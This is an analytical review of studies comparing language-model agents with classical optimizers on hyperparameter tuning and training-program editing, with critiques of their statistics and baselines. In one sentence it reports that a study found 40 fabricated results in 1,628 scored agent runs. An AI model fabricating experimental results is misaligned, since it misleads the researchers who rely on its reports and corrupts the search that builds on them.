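| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 568 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 629 | 61% |
| Agent confined to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 289 | 1% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9910 | 0.0001 | 369 | 19% |

TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES finished within 0.0017 of one another, which is less than one standard error. Only SMAC predicts the scores of untested settings, and it came between the other two, so these results don't suggest that predicting scores makes a classical optimizer good at this task. Each of the three beat random search by roughly 0.01, and the numerical record they all keep is a more likely reason than score prediction. That fits the complaint that agents keep poor track of their own results better than the complaint that they lack a calibrated surrogate.

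### Why the confined agent barely moved

The agent confined to the 14 settings did worse than random search. In nearly 290 runs it improved on Karpathy's values by about 0.0006, while TPE gained about 0.014.

The agent hardly varied the settings it tried. Ferreira and colleagues rescaled each numeric setting's range to 0–1 and measured the straight-line distance between consecutive configurations. The agent's average step was 0.057, equivalent to moving one setting by about 6% of its range and leaving the other twelve unchanged. The average step was 0.41 for TPE, 0.58 for CMA-ES and 1.38 for random search. Over a whole run, a typical setting had a standard deviation of 3.5% of its range under the agent and 20% under TPE.

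The agent's setup may have encouraged this. Its prompt contained the best configuration so far, the earlier results, a warning that large models might crash, and an instruction to return only a list of values. With reasoning switched off, a near-copy of the best configuration is an easy answer, and each near-copy adds another similar row to the history in the next prompt. The same model reached 0.9814 from the same starting point when it could rewrite the program, so it was capable of larger changes.

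### Memory failures

Ferreira and colleagues argue that avoiding memory failures matters more than searching widely. Their evidence is that the top methods ran out of memory on at most 16% of trials and the bottom four on more than 36%. But in their table, SMAC failed on 36% of its trials and still finished close behind TPE. The confined agent also breaks the pattern, since it almost never failed but came last among the methods that used the list.

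The failures also used little of the budget. Multiplying the number of trials by the share that fitted in memory gives about 282 completed runs for TPE, 276 for SMAC, 250 for random search and 245 for the worse version of LLAMBO. So a method that crashed on more than half of its attempts still completed nearly 90% as many runs as TPE. A high failure rate looks more like a result of choosing settings badly than the main reason for a poor score.

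LLAMBO, which Tennison Liu and colleagues published in 2024, can be a poor choice because nobody has calibrated its surrogate's error bars. The surrogate is a language model that predicts how an untested configuration will do, given a description of the task and some earlier configurations with their scores. An acquisition function then uses the predictions to pick the next run.

Both versions ran out of memory about as often as random search. The Optuna version could not learn from its crashes because, according to Ferreira and colleagues' own comparison of the two designs, it hides failed trials from the surrogate. It also reduces every other score to 1 or 0, depending on whether the score is in the top 20%, and picks the attention pattern at random. Ferreira and colleagues take this crash rate as a sign that small and mid-sized models lose track of what has happened, since the models "observe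 full trial history", but that can't be right for the Optuna version.

LLAMBO's original design was given the failed trials, and 48% of its trials still failed. Whether a configuration fits in memory depends on depth, width and batch size together, so the model would have to infer the boundary from rows of numbers. TPE doesn't need to locate the boundary, because it puts crashed trials in its poor group and samples new values close to the good ones. LLAMBO's average step was 1.22, almost as large as random search's, which suggests that past failures had little influence on which configurations it tried next.

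A stronger language model helps LLAMBO, but only on some problems. Brunzema and colleagues reran LLAMBO with Claude Opus 4.8, using a version that prompts the model directly for the next configuration, and compared it with Ax, Meta's standard tool for Bayesian optimization. The table gives the median remaining gap to the best possible result over ten seeds.

| Problem | LLAMBO with Opus 4.8 | Ax |
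|---|---|---|
| Tuning a neural network, Airlines data | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| Tuning a neural network, Covertype data | 3.38 | 3.63 |
| Tuning a neural network, Dionis data | 4.95 | 3.01 |
| Simulated Suzuki reaction, yield | 38.6 | 1.3 |
| Ackley test function, 10 dimensions, disguised | 17.4 | 4.3 |

For the neural networks, the model could propose roughly sensible values, and starting from them gave most of the possible gain. It also started well on the chemical reaction, where it had a description to work from, but it could not converge on the best conditions. On the disguised test function, it had only numbers to work from and did little better than points spread evenly over the space, leaving a gap of 19.3.

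### Larger models and the tie with TPE

Rewriting the program required a more capable model than choosing values for a fixed list of settings. Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters made no progress when editing the code, while the 27-billion-parameter version reached 0.9814. When the models could only tune the fixed list, the same increase in size changed the result only from 0.9908 to 0.9904. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, wrote programs that failed in 87% to 94% of trials, nearly always because of ordinary bugs. Memory failures also became less common as models improved, falling from 19% with the smallest Qwen to 3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5% with Opus 4.6.

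The scores improved somewhat less steadily. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged slightly worse than the 27B Qwen, though its three runs varied much less. Opus 4.6 was the only model to match the classical optimizers.

The averages for Opus and TPE differ by only 0.0002, too little to show that either is better, although Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus "still falls short of TPE". With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.0027 and 0.0019, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0019, nearly ten times the difference itself. If the true difference were 0.0002, each method would need over a thousand 24-hour runs for the difference to reach two standard errors. Opus also had a better average than SMAC and CMA-ES, but chance could explain those differences too. CMA-ES's three runs alone ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. On these numbers, an agent that edits code with Opus 4.6 performs about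 as well as a good classical optimizer.

There is stronger evidence that TPE beats the confined agent, which it leads by about 12 standard errors, and the code-editing agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it leads by about five. Its lead over the code-editing agent with the 27B Qwen is 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive at most, although the classical optimizers reached a similar score about four times as fast.

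It is unclear how far this result applies to agents in general, because Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task. Their evidence that classical optimizers beat language models working alone in a fixed search space also comes almost entirely from Qwen without reasoning. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the 14 settings only as part of Centaur, together with CMA-ES, and the paper reports no run of either model alone in that space. When Yitao Li let Opus 4.6 choose settings on three other tasks, it roughly matched the classical methods in fewer evaluations.

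Their code-editing agent was also more limited than Karpathy's. At each turn it received the best program and a list of past results, and returned a complete new program in a single reply. It could not run a command, open a log or look anything up. Ferreira and colleagues mention that Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. That run used an H100, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but 0.978 is close to what their Opus agent reached in 300 trials.

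The human-chosen ranges favoured the classical optimizers because they indicated where reasonable values lay. This advantage was limited, since more than half of random configurations within the ranges did not fit in memory. Not counting the language models' thinking time favoured the agents.

Ferreira and colleagues posted the paper's fifth version on 17 April 2026, with Opus 4.6 still its strongest model. They have since been adding newer Opus models and more seeds to a public results page.

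### Five attempts with the logs in view

An agent can read training logs, which is supposed to be one of its advantages over a classical optimizer. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use logs and scores to choose better settings. Its 30 tuning tasks are built from 30 public research repositories, which range from image recognition and forecasting to training language models.

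Each task begins with a baseline run, and the agent then has five attempts to improve on it. Before each attempt, it reads a description of the task, the permitted values for each setting, and the configurations, scores and logs of all earlier runs. It replies with a new configuration, and a program checks the values and runs the experiment. The agent cannot change the code. In the main test, every run uses about 10% of the original training budget.

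The score compares the improvement with what the repository or its paper reports:

```
score = (result − baseline) / (published result − baseline),  limited to between −1 and 1
```

The formula also works for tasks where lower is better, because the signs cancel. On one forecasting task, the baseline error is 0.341 and the published error is 0.314, so a configuration with an error of 0.318 scores 0.83.

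Agents responded differently to the same kind of feedback on one task, classifying the papers in a citation network. The baseline accuracy was 83.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first changed four settings at once, and accuracy fell to 82.2%. It then went back to the baseline and changed only the learning rate, which gave 83.8%. Next it added residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, and reached 85.2%. It reran that configuration in its last two attempts. Llama-3.1-8B found a configuration with 85.0% on its first attempt but kept experimenting and ended on one with 81.0%. Gemma2-2B submitted the baseline five times.

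Huai and colleagues tested the value of feedback by hiding the results and logs of the five attempts from one agent, Qwen3-32B, and letting it see only the baseline. Its average score fell from 0.148 to 0.052, with a drop in every category of task, so the agent had been learning something from its experiments. Because the test hid results and logs together, it can't show whether the logs helped more than the results alone.

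The classical baselines were random search, TPE and a version of BOHB. BOHB normally saves compute by giving weak configurations only short runs, but every run here had the same length, so only its rule for proposing settings was used. Huai and colleagues scored each method on both its fifth attempt and the best of its five attempts.

| Method | Fifth attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
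| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.130 | 0.197 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.112 | 0.228 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.110 | 0.261 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.080 | 0.235 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.030 | 0.134 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Gemma2-2B | −0.001 | 0.089 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

Huai and colleagues use the fifth attempt for their main results, and on that measure the better agents are far ahead. But people who tune a model keep the best configuration they find, not the last one. The measure penalises random search, because its last configuration is no more likely to be good than any earlier one. The keep-or-revert rule of the plain loop would have saved the best result in every case.

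On the best of five, random search beats ten of the twelve agents in the full study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is still clearly ahead of random search. GPT-5.5 leads it by 0.022, but the 95% interval runs from −0.116 to 0.156, which doesn't show a clear difference between the two.

Random search probably did so well because Huai and colleagues took the permitted values from the repositories' own scripts and documentation. Drawing at random from a short list of sensible values is a decent strategy, and trying five different configurations gives more chances of a lucky result than running a good configuration twice. TPE had almost no data to learn from. Even its last proposal was based on only five results, which it divided into two good ones and three others. The comparison therefore shows how much a language model's prior knowledge helps at the very start of a search, but it hardly tests classical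 optimizers.

The scores are also noisy. On one task the baseline is 0.928 and the published result is 0.930, so a change of 0.002 in either direction moves the score by a full point. Huai and colleagues ran each commercial model only once per task. When they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside Claude Code, a full coding agent, its fifth-attempt score was 0.332, compared with 0.407 in the simpler set-up. GPT-5.5 also scored lower inside Codex. With single runs, these drops may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the simpler set-up was limiting the models.

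### Newer models with 25 evaluations

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) gave the classical optimizers more to work with and used a more recent language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It tested the model in two ways. In one, the model read the task and the past results and answered with the next configuration. In the other, it worked as an agent that could also write and run Python. The classical methods included ordinary Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process, and TuRBO, which limits the Gaussian process to a small region that grows or shrinks depending on progress.

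Two of the five groups of tasks involve a fixed list of named settings. One is tuning machine-learning models, with 5 shared starting results and 25 new evaluations. The other is tuning databases, with 50 shared starting results and 200 new evaluations.

| Method | 25 model-tuning tasks | 6 database tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Python | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Language model alone | 0.519 | 0.388 |
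| Gaussian process | 0.432 | 0.531 |
| TuRBO | 0.387 | 0.660 |
| CMA-ES | 0.361 | 0.499 |
| TPE | 0.344 | 0.458 |
| Random search | 0.273 | 0.219 |

A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting results, and the Gaussian process's final result usually counts as 0.6. Chen and colleagues average the score over the whole run, so a method that finds a good configuration early scores higher than one that finds it late. They also give the final result some extra weight.

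On model tuning, the language model beat every classical optimizer even without tools, the opposite of the confined Qwen agent's result. The comparison is fairly clean because a model that only answers with a configuration cannot also fit a surrogate. The agent with Python could fit one, so its result is weaker evidence about whether a surrogate is needed.

Part of the agent's advantage came from knowing what the settings meant. When Chen and colleagues hid the names of the task and its settings on six realistic problems, the agent's average fell from 0.595 to 0.465. Hiding the names would not have affected a classical optimizer, which doesn't use them.

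TuRBO won easily on the databases. It had eight times as many new evaluations there, which gives a numerical method more chance to make up for starting with no knowledge of the task. The number of evaluations may be the main reason the studies disagree, since Ferreira and colleagues allowed around 300 trials and Huai and colleagues five. But the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, the database scores came from a statistical model fitted to earlier measurements instead of a running database, and such a model may be easier for another statistical model to learn.

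Chen and colleagues also ran seven language models as agents with Python on one task from each group. On the model-tuning task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.617, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.616 and the Gaussian process 0.585. Three of the seven models scored below the Gaussian process. On the database task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.501 and the Gaussian process 0.432, while the other six models scored between 0.032 and 0.364.

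## Editing the whole program: the loop with and without a surrogate

In the fixed search space of 14 settings, the best val_bpb on autoresearch was about 0.974. An agent that rewrites `train.py` can go beyond those settings, and so can a surrogate if the LLM keeps adding features for it to model. Yu and colleagues tested free editing with and without a surrogate. Their guided system, the Large Discovery Model, did much better than both plain loops, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the surrogate.

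| Run | Processor | Starting val_bpb | Experiments | Best val_bpb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plain loop | H100 | 1.0069 | about 255 | 0.9767 |
| Guided system | H100 | 1.0069 | not given | 0.9342 |
| Long plain loop | H100 | about 1.069 | 875 | 0.9559 |
| Guided system, leaderboard run | B200 | not given | 59 | 0.9023 |

The main comparison is between the first two runs, which used the same coding model. The plain loop levelled off near 0.9767 after about 21 hours of training, while the guided system kept improving after the LLM revised its list of features.

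### The 875-experiment plain loop

Yu and colleagues ran the long plain loop to find out how far a strong agent could get without a surrogate. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent the usual instructions plus one short one to review the whole log, ask whether the latest experiment supported its hypothesis, and plan the next experiment. No human steered the research. The run took about 73 hours of training and went through five phases.

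| Phase | Best val_bpb at the end | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Making the network deeper and wider | 1.0101 | 0.059 |
| Adding a memory for short word sequences | 0.9907 | 0.019 |
| Shrinking the rest of the network around that memory | 0.9587 | 0.032 |
| Repeating and checking the best design | 0.9578 | 0.001 |
| Tuning batch size and learning-rate schedule | 0.9559 | 0.002 |

In the first phase, going to 10 and then 12 layers improved the score a lot, but 14 layers made it worse. The agent concluded that a bigger network would now get too few training steps. To store more knowledge without slowing each step, it came up with an n-gram hash memory.

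An n-gram is a short sequence of tokens, here the last two or three. The program turns it into a row number in a large table and feeds the learned vector in that row into the network. Different sequences sometimes share a row, which adds some error. But looking up a row takes almost no arithmetic, so the model can memorise common sequences and still train at nearly full speed.

With the memory in place, the agent found that the rest of the network was too large for a five-minute run. It cut the width to 640 and then to 512, which brought the largest gain since the first phase. To check its explanation, it removed part of the memory. Training got faster but the score got worse, so the memory's benefit outweighed the slowdown it caused. To measure seed noise, the agent retrained earlier programs and got differences of roughly 0.0003 to 0.0005.

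The last 500 or so experiments improved the score by only 0.0027. Yu and colleagues blame this plateau on the lack of a model of value.

An agent that starts without a surrogate may build one itself. Brunzema and colleagues saw a capable agent write its own Gaussian process and acquisition function in some of their tests, though it sometimes just varied one setting at a time. The logs that Yu and colleagues describe contain written reflections, removal tests and grid searches, but no surrogate written by the agent. The 875-experiment run therefore seems to have used no surrogate and to have performed well.

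### What the factor of 2.4 compares

According to the abstract, the guided system reduced val_bpb 2.4 times as much as "LLM-only reflection" did. That figure is the guided system's reduction of 0.0727 divided by the short plain loop's 0.0301. But the short loop was Karpathy's original. Only the long loop, which did much better, had the added instruction to reflect.

The appendix gives the long loop's starting score as roughly 1.069. This can't be a misprint for 1.0069, because the best score so far never gets worse, and it was 1.0101 at the end of the first phase. If the long loop had also started at 1.0069, its reduction would have been 0.0510 and the factor would have fallen to about 1.4.

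Measured from its actual start, the long loop reduced val_bpb by about 0.113, more than the guided system did. But it started from a poor program, which left more easy improvements to find. It needed two whole phases to reach about 0.991, the score Karpathy's standard program got when Ferreira and colleagues ran it on an H200. Because the starting points differed, the larger reduction is weak evidence that the long loop was the better search.

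The final scores are a fairer basis for comparison. The guided system ended 0.0425 below the short plain loop and 0.0217 below the long one. Its lead is therefore about half as large against the long loop, which had more experiments and an instruction to reflect, even though the long loop began from a worse program. The short loop also wasn't a demanding baseline. One overnight run by Karpathy's own agent went from 0.9979 to 0.9697, though it began by applying some edits that had worked in an earlier run.

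The remaining gap of 0.0217 is at least 40 times the seed noise that the Codex agent measured, so a lucky training run can't explain it, but a lucky search might. Two searches with the same set-up can produce different ideas, and their final scores can differ by far more than seed noise. When Tan and colleagues ran three identical teams of agents on autoresearch, the best and worst seem to have ended about 0.02 apart. Yu and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the guided system or the plain loops. With one run of each, a gap of 0.0217 would be only suggestive. The gap of 0.0425 to the short loop is harder to attribute to luck.

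The comparison also doesn't hold the amount of LLM work equal. A plain loop normally writes one edit for each training run. In tests of its components, the guided system considered 16 or 64 variants per run, and Yu and colleagues list this computation as a limitation. It may be worthwhile, since a surrogate is meant to save training runs. But a plain loop could also spend more effort on each edit, for instance by drafting 16 ideas and choosing one after a long written comparison, and neither of the plain loops did this.

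The text also doesn't give the number of experiments the guided system ran on the H100, so we can't tell whether it reached 0.9342 in fewer experiments than the long loop used or in more. This omission is important because the method is meant to make better use of each experiment.

### The changes credited to the guided system

Yu and colleagues list seven changes that the guided system kept and the improvement due to each. Most of these changes are already in Karpathy's standard program.

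| Change | Listed improvement | In the standard program? |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram hash memory | 0.0275 | No |
| QK-norm | 0.0137 | In nanochat, its parent project |
| Narrower network, width 768 to 640 | 0.0109 | Its width is already 512 |
| Windowed attention and a cap on extreme outputs | 0.0108 | Windowed attention is |
| Squared ReLU, a different activation function | 0.0087 | Yes |
| Value embeddings | 0.0079 | Yes |
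| Muon, an optimizer for the weight matrices | 0.0048 | Yes |

Ferreira and colleagues include the width, the attention windows and Muon in their description of the standard program. The squared ReLU and the value embeddings appear in *karpathy autoresearch*, a walkthrough of the code. The four rows that at least partly match the standard program account for 0.0322, or 38%, of the listed improvement.

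The seven improvements also add up to 0.0843, although the whole run improved val_bpb by only 0.0727. The figures therefore can't all be drops in the best score when the system adopted each change, because those drops couldn't add up to more than the run's total improvement.

The paper doesn't explain the excess. The figures may come from removing one component at a time from the finished program, which would count some of the improvement more than once when components help each other. Suppose the memory alone improves the score by 0.01, a narrower network alone does nothing, and the two together improve it by 0.03. Removing the memory from the finished program then lowers the score by 0.03, and removing the narrowing lowers it by 0.02. These losses add up to 0.05, although the two changes together improved the score by only 0.03. These numbers are invented, but the memory in the long plain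 loop did work best with a smaller network.

Removal tests would also explain why the list includes familiar components, since they can cover parts that were there from the beginning. But then several of the design choices credited to the guided system would be Karpathy's.

The guided system may instead have started from a stripped-down program and had to rediscover standard components, but its starting score of 1.0069 doesn't fit this very well. If we take the listed figures at face value, a program without QK-norm, windowed attention, squared ReLU, value embeddings and Muon should score around 1.04, about 0.046 worse than the standard one. The long plain loop's start of 1.069 is easier to reconcile with a stripped-down program. Or the list may describe a different run from the one behind the headline result. In any of these cases, the list isn't a breakdown of the 0.0727.

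The largest item on the list, the n-gram memory, is also of little use for judging the surrogate, because new mechanisms come from the LLM. Without a surrogate, the long plain loop produced the same kind of memory and then narrowed the network to 640 and below. The guided system's surrogate may well have helped set the size of the memory or the learning rates around it, but nobody has reported how much of the 0.0275 came from that tuning.

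### Removing parts of the guided system

The ablations are better evidence about the surrogate than the main comparison, because each is meant to change one part of the same system. Yu and colleagues kept the five-minute training runs and changed what happened between runs.

The first experiment varied how many candidates the surrogate scored before each run. The version that scored 64 levelled off at a better val_bpb than the version that scored 16.

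This is some evidence that the surrogate's ranking is informative. If the surrogate ranked programs no better than chance, its top-ranked program out of 64 would on average be no better than its top-ranked program out of 16. However, the variants include refinements of the LLM's first proposals, so if further refinement makes programs better, the larger version could have done better even with a random ranking.

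Next they compared three acquisition functions. Choosing by predicted score alone worked about as well as the other two early on, when it was already clear which direction was promising, but it later stalled at a worse score than expected improvement reached. The upper confidence bound did best. The main system used expected improvement, so the method may be able to do better than that system did.

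The success of the upper confidence bound suggests that trying less familiar programs helps in a long search. It is weaker evidence that calibration matters, because a crude bonus for novelty might have worked as well. To show that it does, Yu and colleagues would need to make the error bars too wide or too narrow and see whether the search got worse, and they didn't report such a test.

The version with a fixed list of features kept its surrogate and acquisition function but still levelled off at a worse score than the full system. So at least on this task, using a surrogate to choose well from a fixed list doesn't make up for the missing mechanisms.

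The last comparison was with an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting. It also did worse than the full system, but it lacked both the acquisition function and the large pool of scored candidates, so the gap cannot be attributed to the acquisition function alone. A cleaner control would have the LLM write the same 64 variants and then pick one at random or by its own judgement. Yu and colleagues ran a version of the random control on their molecule task, by setting the acquisition function's weight to zero, but they did not run it on autoresearch.

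The number of repeated runs is not reported for any of these results. The order of the curves agrees with the theory in every case, which is encouraging, but the differences between the acquisition functions in particular could be ordinary variation between searches.

The results also depend heavily on the LLM, and a surrogate doesn't make up for a weak one. Yu and colleagues kept the surrogate and acquisition function but used smaller open-weight models to write the proposals, for 80 rounds each. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters stalled at 0.9965. It reached 0.9825 when it wrote out its reasoning before each proposal, and a 30-billion-parameter coding model reached 0.9801. The short plain loop ended slightly better than any of these, at 0.9767, though it ran about three times as many experiments.

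### The leaderboard run on a B200

The lowest score in the paper, 0.902291, comes from a separate run on a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia processor. The run took 59 experiments, or about five hours of training. On the public autoresearch@home leaderboard, two other systems, FORGE and OVERMIND, had reached 0.9264 and 0.9274 on matching hardware. The guided system scored 0.024 lower than FORGE, the better of the two.

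We can't compare this score directly with the H100 results, because a B200 can do more training in five minutes. The drop from 0.9342 to 0.9023 may be due more to the processor than to the search.

The lead over FORGE and OVERMIND avoids that problem and is large for this metric. It shows that the complete system can produce an excellent training program, but not what the surrogate contributed, since the systems may also differ in their LLMs, instructions and budgets. Yu and colleagues also don't say whether the run began with Karpathy's standard program or with the n-gram memory and other discoveries from the H100 run. Fifty-nine experiments would be remarkably few in the first case, but much less remarkable in the second.

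### Going below the floor of the fixed list

In the benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, the best average within the 14 settings was 0.9739, from a hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run of CMA-ES reached 0.9741. The hybrid's three runs varied so little that none can have ended below about 0.972. Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after 300 trials. For those settings and ranges, 0.972 to 0.974 seems a reasonable practical floor, although nobody has ruled out a better combination.

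Free editing got below this floor of 0.974 both with and without a surrogate. The long plain loop, without a surrogate, ended about 0.018 below it, and the guided system ended about 0.040 below it. The plain result matters more here because it suggests that an agent needs to be able to change the program, but doesn't need a surrogate, to get past the limit of a fixed list.

The long loop's experiments suggest why. None of the 14 settings can add an n-gram memory, so an optimizer limited to them could not have found the Codex agent's final design. When the agent removed part of that memory, the score got worse. This test compared programs from the same run, so it avoids most of the problems of comparing results between research groups.

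Freedom to edit the code doesn't guarantee a better result, at least within a day. The code-editing agent that Ferreira and colleagues ran with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9770 after about 300 experiments, and the short plain loop reached 0.9767 after 255. Both remained above the floor. In the long loop, the agent completed the redesign that brought it to 0.959 only around experiment 375. A one-day comparison could therefore miss the gains from free editing. By then, a classical optimizer has usually found most of the improvement available from a fixed list.

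The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. Ferreira and colleagues used an H200, which has the same computing power as an H100 but faster memory and can therefore fit somewhat more training into five minutes. Their starting program was also better, at 0.991 compared with 1.0069 and 1.069. Both differences favoured the fixed list, yet free editing still produced lower scores, so correcting for them would probably widen the gap.

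This reasoning assumes that both groups used the same validation text and tokenizer, and that their programs differed mainly in ways that the search could change. The second assumption is doubtful because the groups started from different programs. If Yu and colleagues' program had a useful component that the standard program lacks, a search over its settings might also have gone below 0.974. Nobody has run TPE or CMA-ES on that program and that machine. The closest test compared the guided system with a version whose feature list was fixed from the start. The fixed version did worse, which again favours free editing, but its features were not the 14 settings that Ferreira and colleagues used.

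## Whether the limit lies in the ideas proposed or in choosing among them

In both the long plain loop and the guided system, new mechanisms such as the n-gram memory came from the language model. A surrogate can only rank the edits that the agent writes, so it cannot select a better edit that the agent never writes.

How much a good chooser can help depends on the edits it has to choose from. Suppose that, near a plateau, the agent's edits worsen val_bpb by 0.002 on average and their effects follow a normal distribution. On average, the best of 16 such edits is 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 64 is about 2.34 better. A chooser whose predictions have a correlation r of 0.7 with the real effects, about what Claude Opus 5.5 achieved in Bansal and colleagues' test, gets 70% of that advantage. The table gives the average effect of the chosen edit, with a plus sign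 for an improvement.

| Edits to choose from | Standard deviation of their effects | Random pick | Chooser with r = 0.7 | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | −0.0020 | −0.0008 | −0.0002 |
| 64 | 0.001 | −0.0020 | −0.0004 | +0.0003 |
| 16 | 0.002 | −0.0020 | +0.0005 | +0.0015 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the range of ideas matters. With 16 edits and the smaller spread, even a perfect chooser's pick makes the score slightly worse on average. Doubling the spread helps more than quadrupling the number of edits. The plain loop would also gain from a wider spread, because it discards its failures. A randomly picked edit would beat the incumbent 16% of the time instead of 2%. For comparison, Karpathy's agent kept about 3% of its edits.

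### Originality in 3,222 runs

*Heuresis* (2026) compares six search strategies on three kinds of machine-learning research: pretraining language models, reinforcement learning, and unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. One strategy is greedy, like the plain loop. MAP-Elites and Go-Explore each keep an archive of programs. MAP-Elites stores the best program of each kind, so a weak program survives if it is unlike the rest, while Go-Explore returns to stored programs and explores from there. Islands evolves several populations side by side. Curiosity and Omni are divergent strategies, which look for unfamiliar or interesting ideas more than for high scores.

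Across 3,222 scored runs, no idea was rated "Original", and only a few were rated "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. None of these more novel ideas came close to the best scores from known recipes, and only one made a top ten by quality. The choice of strategy affected the quality, variety and novelty of the ideas, but no strategy improved the best available trade-off between quality and novelty.

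The single top-ten place is weak evidence by itself. If each domain had its own top ten, there would be 30 places for 3,222 runs, so if ten ideas counted as novel, about 0.1 of them would be expected there by chance. The distance from the best scores is stronger evidence that the novel ideas were worse. Even so, known recipes have an advantage because other people's experiments have already settled their details, while a new idea may need several attempts before it works well.

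A plain loop can also make progress with known ideas that the current program doesn't yet use. The faster attention routine in Ning and colleagues' study and SwarmResearch's processing of several texts at once were both existing techniques. *Heuresis* is therefore good evidence that agents rarely invent anything, but weaker evidence about how far they can improve a score by combining known techniques.

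The study also confirmed 40 fabrications in 1,628 scored runs. A surrogate fitted to fabricated scores would steer the search towards more of them.

### What the model knew and what it learned from feedback

An agent could also fail to propose a good edit because it doesn't learn enough from its experiments. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* by giving language models problems they knew almost nothing about. The model had 50 trials to find the lowest point of a function, and it saw only the allowed ranges and its past proposals with their scores. The table gives averages over three models. Centaur, from Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

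| Problems | Wins, model vs CMA-ES | Wins, model vs Centaur | Share of the space explored, model vs CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 made-up functions, 2 settings | 82–18 | 81–19 | 35% vs 45% |
| 100 problems based on physics, 2 settings | 40–60 | 33–67 | 22% vs 71% |
| 48 standard test functions, 2 settings | 26–22 | 23–25 | 26% vs 37% |
| 48 standard test functions, 5 settings | 13–35 | 10–38 | 20% vs 41% |

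Redko and colleagues conclude that language models search greedily and do worse than classical methods. In another test, they gave each model ten random points and asked for five more. The next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, and telling the models to act as Bayesian optimizers didn't change this.

The table doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The models won easily on the made-up functions. Redko and colleagues attribute this to the functions' many local minima, where going downhill from almost anywhere gives a decent score. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the most one-sided result on these functions (89–11), explored 71% of the space, more than CMA-ES did. The models lost most clearly on the five-setting functions and the physics problems, where good regions are isolated.

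Redko and colleagues attribute the weakness to how the methods learn. A classical optimizer updates its parameters after every result, while a language model's weights stay fixed and new results enter only through its context. But fixed weights don't rule out learning during a run. The program that fits a Gaussian process doesn't change either, and its predictions change only because it reads more data. Only experiments can settle how well a language model uses its data.

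Results differ on how much feedback contributes. When Huai and colleagues hid past results from Qwen3-32B, it lost about two-thirds of its gain, but this was one mid-sized model choosing from short lists of sensible values. Redko and colleagues used a second set of problems, in which models write kernels (the small programs that run on a graphics processor), and found that the value of feedback depends on how familiar the task is.

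In one comparison, the models wrote kernels either in CUDA, a common language, or in the TVM compiler's much rarer internal language, with up to five rounds of feedback. The share of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose from round to round in CUDA but fell in the TVM language. Feedback therefore helped only where the models already knew the language well.

Another comparison changed the size of the inputs. In one problem, the matrices shrank from thousands of rows and columns to a few hundred. At these less common sizes, TVM's own tuning program, MetaSchedule, beat the language model on about 70% of kernels. MetaSchedule makes random changes to a kernel, predicts the speed of each variant with a model fitted to past measurements, and runs a selection of them. Because this is a surrogate-guided search, its win looks like evidence that choosing better among candidates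 helps.

But MetaSchedule also proposes different kernels. The language models kept using the same generic parameters, even when the prompt stated the exact input size. A surrogate choosing only among their kernels would have had none that fit the input size well.

In both kernel tuning and model training, an agent edits code and gets a number back. But a kernel has to compute a fixed result, so only its speed can improve, whereas an agent in autoresearch can change what the model computes. Testing a kernel also takes far less time than a five-minute training run, so a method that needs many measurements is at less of a disadvantage in kernel tuning. Language models have probably seen a lot of code for training small language models, so in this respect autoresearch is more like writing CUDA than writing in the TVM language.

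However, autoresearch's five-minute limit may have the same effect as an unusual input size. Most published recipes are for much longer training, so generic values from them could be wrong for such a short run. In the long plain loop, the agent first made the network bigger and only later found that a much smaller one worked better.

### Whether more varied ideas help

Before autoresearch, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. It measured how evenly the models planned in each run's first ideas, at most five, were spread across architectures. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. The stronger language models used 3.5 architectures on average and the weaker ones 2.8, so the correlation could simply mean that stronger language models both vary their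 plans more and win more medals.

They therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions, telling some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of tasks on which an agent planned no more than two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another. This shows that forcing an agent to repeat itself does harm, but not that an agent would benefit from more variety than it has by default. The change also removed an instruction to start with a simple idea and work up to advanced ones, which may have been useful for other reasons.

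Later evidence is less favourable to variety. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, running each agent three times on each task with 100 experiments per run. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so only their search strategies differed. On a common scale, the greedy agent, Autoresearch, improved on the starting programs by 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best agent, which searches a tree of programs. The number of distinct kinds of program an agent tried was not significantly associated with its final score.

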